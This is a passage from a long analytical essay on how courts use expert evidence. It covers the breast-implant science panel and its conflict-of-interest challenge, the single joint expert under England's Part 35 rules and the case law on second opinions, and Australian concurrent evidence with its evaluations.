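Tugwell looked at 48 symptoms and signs that women had attributed to implants. For 25 of them, he found no studies with usable data. For 17, no study showed a statistically clear increase, and for the remaining six the studies disagreed. He criticised many studies for relying on women's own unverified reports, failing to record whether symptoms began before or after the implant, or including too few affected women. He could not estimate the risk of the proposed new disease because its definition required the patient to have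 an implant, so a study using it could never find the disease in women without implants.

These limits explain why people read the report so differently. A researcher aligned with the women, quoted by CBS News, said the report's real message was "We don't know." She was right about the 25 symptoms nobody had properly studied, but less fair to the findings on established connective-tissue diseases, for which the panel had substantial evidence.

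Other reviews supported the panel. In 1998, a British group set up by the Chief Medical Officer found no epidemiological evidence of a link to established connective-tissue diseases, and in 1999 the Institute of Medicine's 13-member committee agreed with the panel's general findings. This agreement is some evidence that the panel interpreted the research correctly. But the three groups relied on many of the same studies, so a weakness in those studies could have misled all of them.

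Lieberman and Zuckerman (2000), in *Do Breast Implants Cause Disease?*, objected that five of the 20 studies in essentially the same meta-analysis had not appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Another article from the same advocacy website, *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say About the Safety of Silicone Breast Implants?*, argues that newer research differs from the studies available in 1999. It cites a comparison of women with implants that found those whose silicone had leaked beyond the surrounding scar tissue were more likely to report fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The comparison does not show whether women who were already ill were more likely to report symptoms or have their implants checked. The 1998 and 1999 reviews cannot rule out what later research might find about leaking implants.

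### Settlements before cross-examination

Almost all the Oregon cases settled, so no appeal court reviewed Jones's ruling. The national cases also continued to settle at about the same rate as before, but Pointer told the evaluators in October 1999 that claims of systemic disease had become less valuable. After the report came out, Lemonick had predicted in *Burst Balloon*, a *Time* article, that plaintiffs would find a recent settlement offer of $12,000 to $300,000 each from the manufacturer Dow Corning more attractive.

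Pointer had regarded the written report as a step toward videotaped testimony, which would let juries see both sides question the panel. But the report affected settlement negotiations before the videos were ready. Editors were still working on the videos in March 2001. The report had also become public more than two months before lawyers first questioned the panellists. Some women who settled in that period did so because of conclusions on which nobody had yet cross-examined the panel.

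Judges also began citing the report when deciding whether to exclude expert testimony. In *Grant v. Bristol-Myers Squibb* (2000), an Arizona case, manufacturers used it and other reviews to challenge evidence of systemic disease. Hooper and colleagues describe one federal judge who refused to let a jury hear the panel's findings. The jury awarded the plaintiff $10 million, but the judge later overturned the verdict for lack of reliable scientific evidence.

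### The challenge to Tugwell

A week before the video sessions, the plaintiffs asked Pointer to dismiss the panel and discard its report because of Tugwell's contacts with manufacturers. He had accepted $750 from Bristol-Myers Squibb for attending an arthritis seminar and, according to California Healthline's *Breast Implants*, had agreed to take part in the company's research on arthritis drugs. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Refuses to Reject Report That Found Breast Implants Safe* reports that he had raised $5,500 for conferences from that company and another defendant. A close colleague had received at least $200,000 for work he or she did for a Bristol-Myers Squibb subsidiary. Tugwell's dealings with the companies were not about implants.

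A lawyer for the women said that nobody was accusing Tugwell of deliberate wrongdoing, but that his failure to disclose the contacts undermined trust in the report. The screening had worked at first. Tugwell had disclosed a $5,000 conference donation, but not a $500 one that was discovered later. The form required panellists to report any changes to the selectors, but the selectors had finished their work and disbanded. Nobody had screened the colleague, a biostatistician on Tugwell's team, and the subsidiary was not on the list of companies to avoid.

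Pointer rejected the motion. He found Tugwell's work impartial and noted that most of the contacts came after the report was public. He had allowed panellists to deal with manufacturers on other subjects because a ban would have excluded many of the best-qualified academics. He still let the plaintiffs question Tugwell about the contacts at length on video. Tugwell had reserved the right to resign if they questioned him, but he answered all their questions.

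The contacts are a weak reason to reject the panel's conclusion, especially since the other panellists and the Institute of Medicine agreed with it. Another panellist's contact with a manufacturer's paid consultant seems more worrying. The two had discussed studies central to the panel's work, and the consultant had recommended a book that people considered favourable to the manufacturers. The panellist did not know that the consultant worked for a manufacturer, and she suggested the consultant for the panel's second conference.

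The plaintiffs' lawyers also argued more broadly that researchers had come to depend so much on private funding that a search for unbiased scientists was hopeless. A disclosure form can reveal an individual's grant from a manufacturer, but it cannot correct a field whose research agenda and careers depend on industry. Pointer responded by letting lawyers question the panellists about bias. He later said that he should also have given the panellists written instructions on conflicts and repeated them periodically. Hooper and colleagues recommend such instructions, along with checks on assistants and a way to report conflicts that arise after appointment.

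### Delay and the court's questions

Most of the panellists thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines. They lost time waiting for documents, arranging legal representation and working out how to communicate. Their lawyer wanted them to hold calls on a special line with someone from his office listening, but they soon began speaking directly. They also had no chair or central editor to turn four chapters into one report. Some of the delays were avoidable, but others came from letting the parties question the panel properly.

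A slow review can be out of date before a jury sees it. In 1997, Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims* quoted a commentator who warned that the approach "ages quickly" as knowledge changes. Pointer had made nearly the same argument against a national panel in 1994.

Some of the plaintiffs' lawyers objected to Pointer's instruction that the panellists use the standards of proof of their own fields, which are usually stricter than the law's. Suppose a study estimates a relative risk of 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.8. Many scientists would call this inconclusive, because the results are compatible with no increase in risk. A plaintiff's lawyer could reply that the best estimate is above 2. A neutral expert can report the estimate and its uncertainty and leave the judge to apply the legal standard.

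Other plaintiffs' lawyers complained that the panel had ignored clinical evidence, such as patients who became ill after receiving implants and recovered when surgeons removed them. They also wanted a pathologist or a polymer chemist on the panel. Pointer had let both sides comment on his draft questions and had adopted many of their suggestions, so the questions were not entirely the court's own. But consultation cannot guarantee that the list includes every important question or that the panel has the right experts for each one.

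Participants' opinions of the panels mostly depended on which side had won. Defence lawyers found the national report extremely useful, while most plaintiffs' lawyers thought it had little value, but lawyers on both sides generally considered the video procedure fair. In Oregon, the evaluators interviewed the lawyers at a conference Jones had convened in his chambers, which may have discouraged criticism of him.

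The panellists criticised the procedure but supported the use of panels. One thought the report should be judged on its scientific merits, without questioning by lawyers. But Hulka and other panellists wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000 that courts should use such panels more often, because they could supply unbiased information. All the panellists told the evaluators they would consider serving again, though perhaps under different conditions. Hooper and colleagues were more cautious and recommended panels only for extraordinary cases, because they are expensive and difficult to run.

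### One report for thousands of cases

A mistake by Pointer's panel could have affected thousands of women, whereas a mistake by a neutral expert in a single lawsuit usually affects only that lawsuit. If any panel had a 10 per cent chance of answering the main question wrongly, separate panels for 27,000 cases would give about 2,700 wrong answers. One shared panel would give the same number on average, but with a 10 per cent chance that all 27,000 cases got the wrong answer.

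Separate panels would also contradict each other, which would warn judges that something was wrong. This advantage is smaller if the panels all read the same flawed studies, because they would then tend to make the same mistake. A shared panel can also review the evidence more carefully, and it treats women with similar claims alike. The law professors Laurens Walker and John Monahan had the opposite worry about Pointer's report, that courts would waste its benefits by using it inconsistently. Hooper and colleagues replied that courts were citing it consistently. Consistent citation promotes equal treatment, but it would also spread any undetected error.

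One advantage of the Oregon advisers' separate reports was that the judge and the parties could see Greenlick's partial disagreement. The members of Pointer's national panel instead discussed their work before agreeing on a joint conclusion, so their agreement was weaker evidence than four independent conclusions would have been, although each member's chapter let readers check the reasoning.

One national panellist wished Pointer had appointed two people from each discipline, so that no finding depended on a single specialist. The two would have had to write their first assessments separately to help catch errors. Hooper and colleagues thought a second specialist in each field might have doubled the cost. That would have added $940,000, or about $35 for each of the 27,000 cases.

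## The single joint expert in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a judge can order the two sides to share a single joint expert, and may then hear only one opinion on the issue. An American judge who wants a neutral opinion usually has to find the expert, and the parties can still call their own experts.

### Lord Woolf's diagnosis

The single joint expert grew out of *Access to Justice*, an inquiry into the civil courts by the senior judge Lord Woolf, who published an interim report in June 1995 and a final one in 1996. According to the inquiry's consultation paper on expert evidence (1996), he blamed the cost, delay and complexity of litigation mainly on its uncontrolled adversarial nature. The Lawyer's *Streamlining the system* reports that expert witnesses were the inquiry's second-biggest concern, after discovery, in which the parties hand over their documents. It also mentions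 a case in which ten parties each had permission to call ten experts.

Like the American judges in the Federal Judicial Center's surveys, Woolf thought that some experts acted as advocates. He said solicitors encouraged this by pressing experts to "improve" their reports, and that some told their experts not to agree on anything when a court ordered opposing experts to meet. Solicitors also tended to choose only the most senior specialists, which caused delays.

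In the interim report, Woolf proposed that courts should have wider powers to appoint neutral experts, and that the parties should normally appoint experts jointly in most claims below £10,000. Critics replied that a court-appointed expert could usurp the judge's role, and that experts on an approved list would lose touch with their professions. They expected the parties to hire their own experts anyway, which would wipe out any saving. They also argued that many fields contain legitimate differences of opinion, which a court needs to hear. Woolf accepted that a neutral expert might sometimes be a third expert, but thought this person would usually justify the cost by helping the parties settle or assisting the judge.

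A joint appointment answers some of these objections because the parties choose the expert. Lee (1997) lists four advantages that Woolf saw in a single expert: a better chance of impartiality, savings in time and money, more settlements, and more equality between the parties. The last matters most to a party that could not afford an expert as eminent as its opponent's.

The Nuffield Foundation's *Improving civil justice reform major reviews* (2026) lists Woolf's review among those whose recommendations took effect almost in full. *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998), in force from 26 April 1999, let a judge direct that "one expert only" should give evidence on an issue.

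### What Part 35 lets a judge order

The current text of the rules on expert evidence, the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, gives experts a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. Parties need the court's permission to use expert evidence, and the court should allow only what it reasonably needs to resolve the case. In small claims and on the fast track, which handles fairly simple cases with short trials, a court that permits expert evidence will normally allow only one expert on each issue.

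The expert's duty to the court is the weaker part of the reform, because it cannot correct for lawyers choosing favourable experts. The court's power to order a joint expert changes who chooses and briefs the witness.

A judge can order a single joint expert when two or more parties want expert evidence on the same issue. If they cannot agree on a person, the judge may choose from a list they supply or set another way to select one. Each party may send the expert its own instructions but must copy them to the other side at the same time. Unless the judge orders otherwise, the expert can recover the whole fee from either party, which then has to pursue the other for its share. The judge may also cap the fee in advance. In isurv's account of *Kranidiotes v Paschali*, a dispute over control of a company, the cap was £10,000. The accountant appointed as the expert realised he could not value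 the company for that amount, and the court ended his appointment.

Each party may send the expert written questions once, normally within 28 days of receiving the report, and only to clarify it. The answers become part of the report.

Suppose the warehouse judge orders a joint metallurgist to say whether sound steel joints can fail at 200 kilograms per square metre in extreme cold. The owner and the design firm see each other's letters to the metallurgist, so neither can supply a misleading temperature without the other seeing it. Neither can shop for a favourable metallurgist to present to the court. Because both sides pay, the metallurgist has no single client to please, but one who depends on court work might still hesitate to offend an insurer that appears in many cases.

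Joint instruction is also more open than instruction by one party. Woolf wanted to end the confidentiality of communications between an expert and the client's lawyers once the expert was preparing a report for the court. Part 35 is a compromise under which every expert must state the substance of all material instructions, but the court will not normally order a party to produce the documents themselves unless it has reason to think the statement is inaccurate or incomplete.

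The judge does not have to order a joint expert. A Ministry of Justice practice direction states that one expert should deal with an issue "where possible", then lists circumstances for the judge to consider. These include the amount in dispute, the complexity of the issue and whether a party has already hired an expert. The judge should also consider whether the area of knowledge is settled or specialists are likely to hold a range of opinions, and whether written questions might leave some issues untested.

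### *Daniels v Walker* and the second opinion

Within a year or so, the Court of Appeal had to decide what happens when a party agrees to a joint expert and then dislikes the report. Woolf, by then head of the civil appeal court, gave the leading judgment interpreting his own reform.

The claimant in *Daniels v Walker* was seven when a car hit him, and his injuries meant he would need care for life, according to Litigation Letter's *Instructing Second Expert*. The driver admitted liability, so the dispute was about money, and full-time care would cost far more than part-time care. The two sides agreed to instruct an occupational therapist, a specialist in how people with disabilities manage daily tasks and what help they need.

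The defendant was unhappy with her recommendations and asked for permission to use another expert, as the Law Gazette reported. He also objected to the instructions that the claimant's side had given her, according to isurv's *Daniels v Walker*. The trial judge refused, but the Court of Appeal allowed the defendant's appeal on 3 May 2000. Woolf held that separate instructions were proper if the parties could not agree on joint ones, so the defendant's objection did not invalidate the report. But with so much money at stake, it was reasonable for the defendant to want another expert to examine the claimant.

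Woolf described a joint report as the first step in obtaining expert evidence, and hoped that in most cases it would also be the last. A party that remains dissatisfied should go through these stages:

1. It puts written questions to the joint expert.
2. If the answers do not settle the matter, it may obtain a report from its own expert, provided its reasons "are not fanciful" and the court agrees.
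3. The experts meet and try to narrow their disagreement.
4. The court decides what further evidence it needs. Experts testify in person only as a last resort, because of the cost.

Each stage costs more than the one before, so the parties pay for a full contest between experts only when cheaper methods have failed. In a small claim, the court may stop at the written questions.

Judges have applied the test flexibly. *'For Reasons Which Are Not Fanciful'* (2022), an article in the *Financial Remedies Journal*, describes two cases with different outcomes. In *Bulic v Harwoods* (2012), a car owner blamed his engine's failure on poor servicing and a defect, while the defendants said an unknown person had overfilled the engine with oil. The owner lost confidence in the joint expert and asked for his own a week before the trial. He won on appeal because the question was technical and central to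 the case, and the judge thought he would have an understandable grievance if nobody properly evaluated his criticisms.

In *Hinson v Hare Realizations* (2020), a claim for hearing loss caused by noise, the joint expert's evidence was again technical and central. The claimant had good reason to abandon it, but the court refused to allow a new expert. His side had originally chosen the joint expert and already questioned them twice, and a late change would have delayed the trial and greatly increased the cost of a modest case. A party therefore cannot count on a second opinion even when its criticism of the first is sound.

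The staged procedure remains in use. *The Single Joint Expert and Lord Woolf's staggered approach* (Mosby, 2024) describes a recent appeal in which the judge held that a lower court had refused a party its own expert too early. The lower court had not followed Woolf's stages, so it lacked the evidence to decide reliably.

### *Peet* and the limits on testing

Eighteen months after *Daniels*, the Court of Appeal took a stricter approach in *Peet v Mid-Kent Healthcare Trust*. The claimant was a child born with cerebral palsy, and the hospital trust had agreed to pay 95 per cent of the full value of the claim. The two sides jointly instructed seven non-medical experts to work out that value. Litigation Letter's *Interviewing single joint expert* says that the parents and their lawyers wanted to meet each expert without the trust's representatives, to discuss the evidence and test its strength.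 Their solicitors argued that having the trust's lawyers present would inhibit and traumatise the family, according to isurv's *Peet v Mid-Kent Healthcare NHS Trust*.

Law Gazette's *Medical negligence* reports that the court refused, holding that both sides must know exactly what information a joint expert receives, so neither may meet the expert alone without the other's written consent. Private talks between American judges and their experts raise the same objection, since the absent side cannot correct a mistake.

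Woolf also held that a joint expert's report should normally be the evidence on its subject, without cross-examination, and that any questioning at trial should be as limited as possible, even when large sums are at stake. He was concerned about the expense of contesting non-medical evidence and about the stress and delay for the claimant. According to the White Book, the standard guide to civil procedure, both sides could cross-examine a joint expert with some restraint, but Litigation Letter's *Joint Single Experts* reports that Woolf declined to endorse this as a general rule.

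Some lawyers thought that *Peet* had largely undone *Daniels*. Simon Allen, a solicitor, doubted in the Law Gazette's *Limitations on expert evidence* that the "not fanciful" test would survive, and worried that medical experts might be next. Sanghera, a serving district judge, agreed in *One expert or two?* that a party would now need special circumstances, but he welcomed the change and complained that parties too often asked for separate experts when one would do. Allen was too pessimistic about the test, since judges were still quoting it approvingly in 2020. His unease about cross-examination was better founded, because a written question that asks only for clarification gives the expert time to prepare a careful answer, and the lawyer normally gets no follow-up.

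### When a judge may reject the joint opinion

A joint expert's report does not bind the judge. The leading case is *Coopers Payen v Southampton Container Terminal* (2003), in which a load containing a 600-tonne press toppled from a trailer in the port. Lloyd's Law Reports' *Coopers Payen Limited and Another v. Southampton Container Terminal Limited* (2004) describes the question as whether the terminal had taken reasonable care of the load. It was appropriate for the parties to cross-examine the joint expert in this case because his report arrived very late and he had not considered all the written questions.

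The Court of Appeal held that the weight of a joint opinion depends on the other evidence. If everyone accepts the facts and the expert is the only witness on the point, a judge could hardly ever find the opinion wrong. isurv's *Coopers Payen Ltd v Southampton Container Terminal Ltd* gives valuation as an example of an issue on which a judge may depart from the joint expert only in exceptional circumstances and for a fully explained reason. But if an expert's estimate of a vehicle's speed conflicts with an eyewitness's account, the judge has to consider whether the two can be reconciled, look for a reason why either might be mistaken, and choose without any presumption in the expert's favour.

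Another expert can also contradict a joint expert. In *HJ v Burton Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust*, Turner (2018) decided an appeal about a girl whose shoulder, arm and hand were injured at birth. Professor Giddins, a jointly instructed hand surgeon, had given a written opinion on what she would be able to do. Each side also had its own care expert. The claimant's, the occupational therapist Rachel Jenkins, thought the girl would need more help than Giddins's report implied, for example with lifting an unwilling toddler into a car when she grew up and had children.

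The trial judge accepted some of Jenkins's evidence and awarded about £578,000. The hospital argued that a therapist could not overrule a joint surgical expert. Turner disagreed, because both specialists knew something about the practical effects of the injury and Jenkins had more hands-on experience. On childcare, the trial judge had found the hospital's proposals closer to Giddins's view and preferred them to Jenkins's. Turner regretted that neither side had shown Giddins Jenkins's report and asked for his response. The Supreme Court later recommended a similar step, written questions, in *Griffiths*.

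These decisions establish what judges may do, but not how often they do it. In both cases the judge had something to weigh against the joint expert's opinion. The metallurgist's answer on cold steel might be the only evidence on that point, in which case the warehouse judge would have little basis for rejecting it.

### How often parties use joint experts

In a parliamentary written answer, the Lord Chancellor summarised a 2001 government evaluation of joint experts. It concluded that they appeared to have worked well, had probably encouraged earlier settlement and "may have cut costs". It also cautioned that it was too early for a definitive view on costs, because statistics were hard to obtain and the anecdotes conflicted.

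Goriely, Moorhead and Abrams (2002), in *More Civil Justice?*, asked people who handled claims how the reforms had changed their work. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the study, also titled *More Civil Justice?*, joint experts were still fairly rare on liability but less so on the amount of compensation. In large cases, each side still commonly hired its own key experts. Lawyers had mostly stopped using experts with a reputation for partisanship, but often found it hard to get follow-up information from a joint expert.

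The best figures come from the Ministry of Justice's *Monetary claims in the county courts (1996-2003)* (2010). In 2002 and 2003, researchers collected data from the files of 2,120 cases in seven courts, leaving out small claims. The parties asked for joint experts in about a third of the cases where they wanted expert evidence. Cases with a joint expert were more likely to settle.

That link is weak evidence that joint experts cause settlements. Parties who can agree on an expert may already be closer to agreeing on a payment, and judges may be more willing to order a joint expert when the dispute is simple. The study also compared its cases with older ones from six of the courts. The median case took 314 days before the reforms and 313 days after. Easier disputes were probably more likely to settle without reaching court after 1999, leaving harder cases in court, which could hide an improvement.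 But the comparison gives no sign that the reforms as a whole made the typical court case faster, and it cannot isolate the effect of joint experts.

The Ministry's summary does not break down the use of joint experts by claim value. Other evidence suggests that joint experts are most common where less money is at stake or where the dispute is only about the amount. For low-value cases, the rules practically require a single expert. The evidence on cost is weaker. Goriely and colleagues noted insurers' analyses suggesting that average case costs rose substantially after 1999, but many other parts of the system had changed at the same time.

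Later surveys of experts suggest that joint instruction did not become as common as Woolf had hoped. The New Law Journal (2013) reported a survey of 165 experts by Bond Solon, a training company, in which 82 per cent said that demand for their work as joint experts had fallen or stayed the same over the previous year. Because this figure combines "fallen" with "stayed the same", it is poor evidence of a decline. *Fifteen years of the Civil Procedure Rules*, by Koch, Thorns and colleagues, reports a July 2014 survey of 21 experienced experts. About 90 per cent thought that courts and parties used joint experts less often than the reformers had envisaged, although most comments about the method were positive. Many of those surveyed had little or no experience as joint experts. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, and the survey is now twelve years old.

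Timing may be one reason for the limited use of single joint experts. A claimant often needs an expert to find out whether the case is worth bringing, and the defendant then hires one to respond. By the time a judge considers the matter, both sides may already have reports. According to the New Law Journal, the judge must then either impose a third expert or let the existing two continue and try to narrow their differences. The choice often depends on cost and delay, and a new expert may add to both.

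### One opinion in a divided field

The main objection to a joint expert is that specialists may disagree without the judge finding out. Suppose that 70 per cent of metallurgists think that sound joints can fail at 200 kilograms in extreme cold, and 30 per cent think that they cannot. If the parties choose a joint expert more or less at random, there is a 30 per cent chance that the judge will hear only the minority view. With rival party experts, the judge always hears both views, but they look evenly matched even though most metallurgists hold the first.

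The rules address this problem directly by requiring the expert to summarise any range of opinion. If the metallurgist did this well, the judge would learn about both the majority and minority views, which is better information than either arrangement would otherwise provide. But about 80 per cent of the experts surveyed by Koch and colleagues said that reports did not adequately reflect the range of opinion. Some considered it pedantic to set out the alternatives before giving their own view. The question covered all expert reports, but the omission is most serious when no opposing expert is there to mention what was left out.

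Valuing a private company illustrates the risk. *'For Reasons Which Are Not Fanciful'* quotes English judges who have called such valuations "among the most fragile" that a court can obtain, because nobody is selling the shares and two valuers using the same method can reach very different figures. In one divorce case, *FW v FH* (2019), the couple agreed on a joint valuation by a firm of accountants. Both were dissatisfied with it, and each obtained permission to hire another valuer, so the case had three experts instead of the two it would have had if each side had hired its own from the start.

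Construction disputes can raise similar difficulties. The trade magazine Building reported that Woolf acknowledged in a speech to construction lawyers that joint experts were controversial in their field.

Written questions and second opinions are supposed to expose a joint expert's mistakes, but a lawyer may need specialist help to use them. The warehouse owner's solicitor cannot ask why the metallurgist ignored a test without knowing the test exists. To get permission for a second expert, the solicitor also has to show what is wrong with the first report. *'For Reasons Which Are Not Fanciful'* describes this as circular, because a party needs another expert's opinion to show that it should be allowed one. Most parties to divorce cases who ask for a second expert first pay for a report from a "shadow" expert.

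As Sanghera points out, the rules restrict the evidence a party can use at trial and the costs it can recover from the other side, but each party remains free to hire a private adviser. Woolf's own proposal allowed for such advisers. Suppose a metallurgist's report costs £4,000. Two party experts would cost £8,000 and one joint expert £4,000. If each side also pays an adviser £2,000 to check the joint report and draft questions, the total is £8,000 again, although the advisers may have caught a mistake.

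If only the design firm can afford an adviser, the arrangement also loses much of the level playing field that Woolf wanted. The firm will know which weaknesses in the joint report to attack, while the owner has to take the report on trust. Even so, the owner is probably better off than under the old system, in which the firm could have called an expert and he could not.

Judges in cases about children have suggested a way to decide when one expert opinion is not enough. In *Re SK* (2007), the judge asked whether a medical report was pivotal and whether a party could effectively cross-examine its author without another report. In an earlier case, Lord Justice Wall pointed out that a second opinion need not prolong the dispute, because if it confirms the first, the parties may have little left to argue about.

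By this test, the owner should probably get a second metallurgist, because the case depends on the cold steel and a lawyer could not challenge the answer without help. A cheaper first step would be to ask the joint expert whether other qualified specialists could reasonably disagree, much as Pointer asked his science panel. If the metallurgist says yes, the judge knows a second opinion is worth paying for. But if the metallurgist wrongly says no, the judge is unlikely to find out unless one of the parties has paid somebody else to check.

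## Experts giving evidence together in Australian courts

Many Australian courts let each side keep its own expert but question the experts together. When the owner's engineer makes a claim about cold steel, the design firm's engineer is sitting beside him and can reply at once. With a single joint expert, no other specialist is in the witness box to reply.

### How the practice spread

Concurrent evidence grew out of experiments in the 1970s, according to Edmond. In his Federal Court of Australia paper, Justice Rares gives much of the credit to Justice John Lockhart, who presided over the Trade Practices Tribunal, a competition tribunal. One of the earliest detailed descriptions is in a decision reported in 1995, in which Lockhart's tribunal heard four economists. After all the other evidence, each economist took the oath and explained their opinion, then each commented on the others'. The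 lawyers could cross-examine the economists one by one, or put questions on one subject to all of them before moving to the next. The economists' oral evidence took three and a half hours.

In 1985 Justice Rogers had experts give evidence together in *Spika Trading v Royal Insurance*, an insurance case in the Supreme Court of New South Wales. This was one of the first uses of the method in a court. By 1992 Sir Laurence Street, a former chief justice of the state, was using it in arbitrations and had published standard directions for it. In 2000 the Australian Law Reform Commission encouraged panels of experts wherever appropriate. The commission recommended that the Family Court and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed federal government decisions, adopt procedures modelled on the Federal Court's rules. The tribunal's *Paper presented at the Australasian Conference of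 Planning and Environment Courts* reproduces this recommendation.

Concurrent evidence became routine in the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, mainly because its chief judge, Peter McClellan, was enthusiastic about it. As it spread there, neutral experts almost disappeared. Between March 2004 and April 2005 the court had 171 court-appointed experts. In 2010 it appointed none, and the parties agreed on only five joint experts. Rares attributes the decline partly to the rise of concurrent evidence. These figures reflect the court's preference and don't measure whether its decisions improved.

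In *Speech delivered to the 16th Inter-Pacific Bar Association Conference 2006, Sydney* (2006), Justice Garry Downes, president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, explained why he preferred hearing experts together to using a single expert. A retired judge, Hal Sperling, had described a case about whether a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in a patient's lungs. Two experts looked at the same X-ray, and one thought the substance was obviously there while the other saw only normal variation. Sperling asked what a judge was supposed to do with this disagreement. Downes answered that the judge should certainly not ask a single expert, because that expert might have been either of these two, and the choice between them would have decided the case.

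This is a good argument for hearing both experts, but it is less helpful on how a judge should then read the X-ray. Downes thought the judge could look at the context and at the criteria each expert had used, which is roughly what English judges do with conflicting reports.

### The conference and the joint report

The Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016) sets out the court's current procedure. The court's *Practice Notes* index, which has entries as recent as September 2026, still lists the version of 25 October 2016.

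Ideally, the parties try to agree on the questions, the relevant facts and the assumptions before anyone hires an expert, and the court can order them to try. Lawyers must also give their expert all the relevant information, including anything that harms their client's case. These steps help prevent one-sided briefing.

The court may then order the experts to meet. Lawyers do not attend unless the court decides otherwise. They must not encourage an expert to withhold agreement, something Lord Woolf had accused some English solicitors of doing. A court official or another suitable person may chair the meeting. The code of conduct requires experts to use their own judgment and try to agree. If they can't agree, they must work out why.

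After the meeting, the experts normally write their joint report, which also covers any points of partial agreement. In some cases, especially disputes over Aboriginal land rights, a court official may draft it for the experts to confirm.

Sometimes the joint report ends the experts' dispute. Rares ordered one in a case between the Australasian Performing Right Association and Monster Communications, according to an earlier version of his Federal Court of Australia paper. Each expert turned out to accept everything in the other's report, provided that the other's assumptions were right. The court could then decide from ordinary evidence which assumptions were right. In the investment case described earlier, the experts did not discover that they were answering different questions until they were giving evidence together.

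More often, a large disagreement shrinks to one or two points. A joint report in the warehouse case might look like this:

| Question | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What was the load if the drain was clear? | Agreed: about 100 kg per square metre | Weight of the snow |
| What was the load if the drain was blocked? | Agreed: about 200 kg per square metre | The design firm's engineer withdraws his figure of 300, because he had forgotten the overflow |
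| Was the drain blocked? | Left to the court | Depends on the caretaker and his photograph |
| Would sound joints hold 200 kg in ordinary winter weather? | Agreed: yes | The building code's safety margin |
| Could sound joints fail at 200 kg in extreme cold? | Disputed | The engineers rely on tests of different steels |

The owner's engineer would probably have noticed the overflow sooner than a judge or a lawyer, so the design firm's engineer would have corrected his figure before the trial. The lawyers would also know which facts matter. They would need to question the caretaker about the drain, but would not need to spend time on how much the snow weighed.

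### In the courtroom

The experts usually give evidence after the ordinary witnesses have finished. The practice note lets the judge vary the procedure, but in outline it runs as follows:

1. The judge explains the process. The experts take the oath together and sit together with their papers.
2. Each expert summarises his or her opinion and the main points in dispute.
3. The judge takes the issues one at a time, often using the joint report as an agenda. The experts can comment on each other's answers and question each other.
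4. The lawyers name the topics on which they want to cross-examine, then question any of the experts on each topic.
5. The experts may sum up their views at the end, including any changes of mind.

A lawyer can still cross-examine one expert at length in the traditional way, and the judge may then ask the others to comment. Rares once had seven experts in the jury box. They shared one microphone, and only the person holding it could speak. In a case about pharmaceuticals, the experts drew molecular structures on a whiteboard, each adding to the others' drawings in a different colour, and a printout of the drawings became evidence.

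Rares thinks experts give straighter answers when a colleague who understands the subject can immediately expose a bad one. A lawyer who gets a baffling answer can ask his own expert what it means, and may learn that it is evasive or that he misunderstood a good answer. In the car-fire case described at the start, an opposing expert sitting beside the witness could have pointed out that Birkett's question about brass had no single answer.

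The arrangement could also help with the cold steel. Suppose the design firm's engineer mentions an experiment in which sound joints failed at 200 kilograms. The owner's lawyer may not know what to ask about it, but the owner's engineer can ask which steel the researchers used and then explain that the warehouse joints were made of a tougher grade. The judge still can't test either claim, but has at least heard the relevant question and seen whether the other engineer could answer it.

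### What the evaluations measured

Reformers often cite *Australian Judicial Perspectives on Expert Evidence*, a 1999 survey of judges by Ian Freckelton, Prasuna Reddy and Hugh Selby. According to Rares, 35 per cent of the judges considered bias the most serious problem with expert evidence. Another 35 per cent chose a problem with how experts present their evidence or how lawyers test it: poor questioning by the expert's own side (14 per cent), poor cross-examination (11 per cent) or the experts' difficult language (10 per cent).

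Edmond reports that the judges surveyed identified bias as the most pressing problem with expert evidence. That is true if each complaint is counted separately, but the complaints about communication, taken together, were just as common. This matters because concurrent evidence could easily improve communication without reducing bias. The survey recorded what judges thought was wrong with expert evidence, so it couldn't show whether concurrent evidence would solve those problems.

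The Administrative Appeals Tribunal published an evaluation of its use of concurrent evidence in November 2005. It had used the method in nearly 50 selected cases, recorded statistics, and asked tribunal members, lawyers and experts for their opinions. Downes described the study in May 2006 and reported that the method was "generally effective and broadly liked, even by lawyers", but gave no figures.

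The tribunal tried the method in ordinary compensation and veterans' cases, where people complained that the same doctors always appeared for the same side, so the result is more relevant to everyday litigation than a success with a few distinguished academics would be. But the tribunal selected the cases and may have picked ones that suited the method. Downes called the evaluation scientific but did not mention a comparison group of similar cases heard in the usual way.

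Judges and tribunals have often compared the length of hearings in which experts gave evidence together with their own estimates of how long those hearings would have taken if the experts had testified separately.

| Dispute | Time taken | Estimate for an ordinary hearing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of the Coonawarra wine region | 5 weeks | 6 months | Downes |
| Value of an easement, with four valuers | 1¼ days | Well over 6 days | Rares |
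| Traffic engineering in a planning case | Less than 1 day | A week or more | Edmond |
| British telecommunications appeal | 1 morning | 1 to 2 days | Rares |

In the easement case, two valuers put the value at between $20 million and $30 million, and the other two at little more than $1 million. Rares, then a barrister in the case, recalls that the expert reports from all fields made a pile more than a metre high. Experts in most other fields agreed on everything in their joint reports, and the remaining disputes outside valuation took 10 to 30 minutes each.

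The same cases were not also heard in the ordinary way, so the savings are estimates, mostly from people who liked the method. Successful cases are also more likely to be mentioned in speeches. Even so, some of the estimated savings are so large that the estimates could be badly wrong and still leave a real saving, at least in cases with many experts.

A shorter hearing doesn't necessarily make a case cheaper, because the experts have to meet and write the joint report first. If the two warehouse engineers each spend two days on this at $3,000 a day, the report costs $12,000. If a day in court costs the two sides $15,000 between them, the report has to save 0.8 of a day to pay for itself. With only two engineers, it may not save that much. One expert told Edmond that costs to the court might seem to have fallen, but costs to the expert's clients had risen by 150 per cent. This is one person's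 estimate, but figures for hearing time don't include these costs.

England has also tried the method, and a practice direction under Part 35 now provides for it. Hazel Genn studied a Manchester pilot in *Getting to the truth* (2013). Rares cites her study and research on an Australian bushfire case as evidence that some experts found it helpful to be able to intervene and question each other. He also cites the Civil Justice Council's 2016 review of concurrent evidence in England for a less welcome effect, that judges may take a larger part in the questioning than they normally would.

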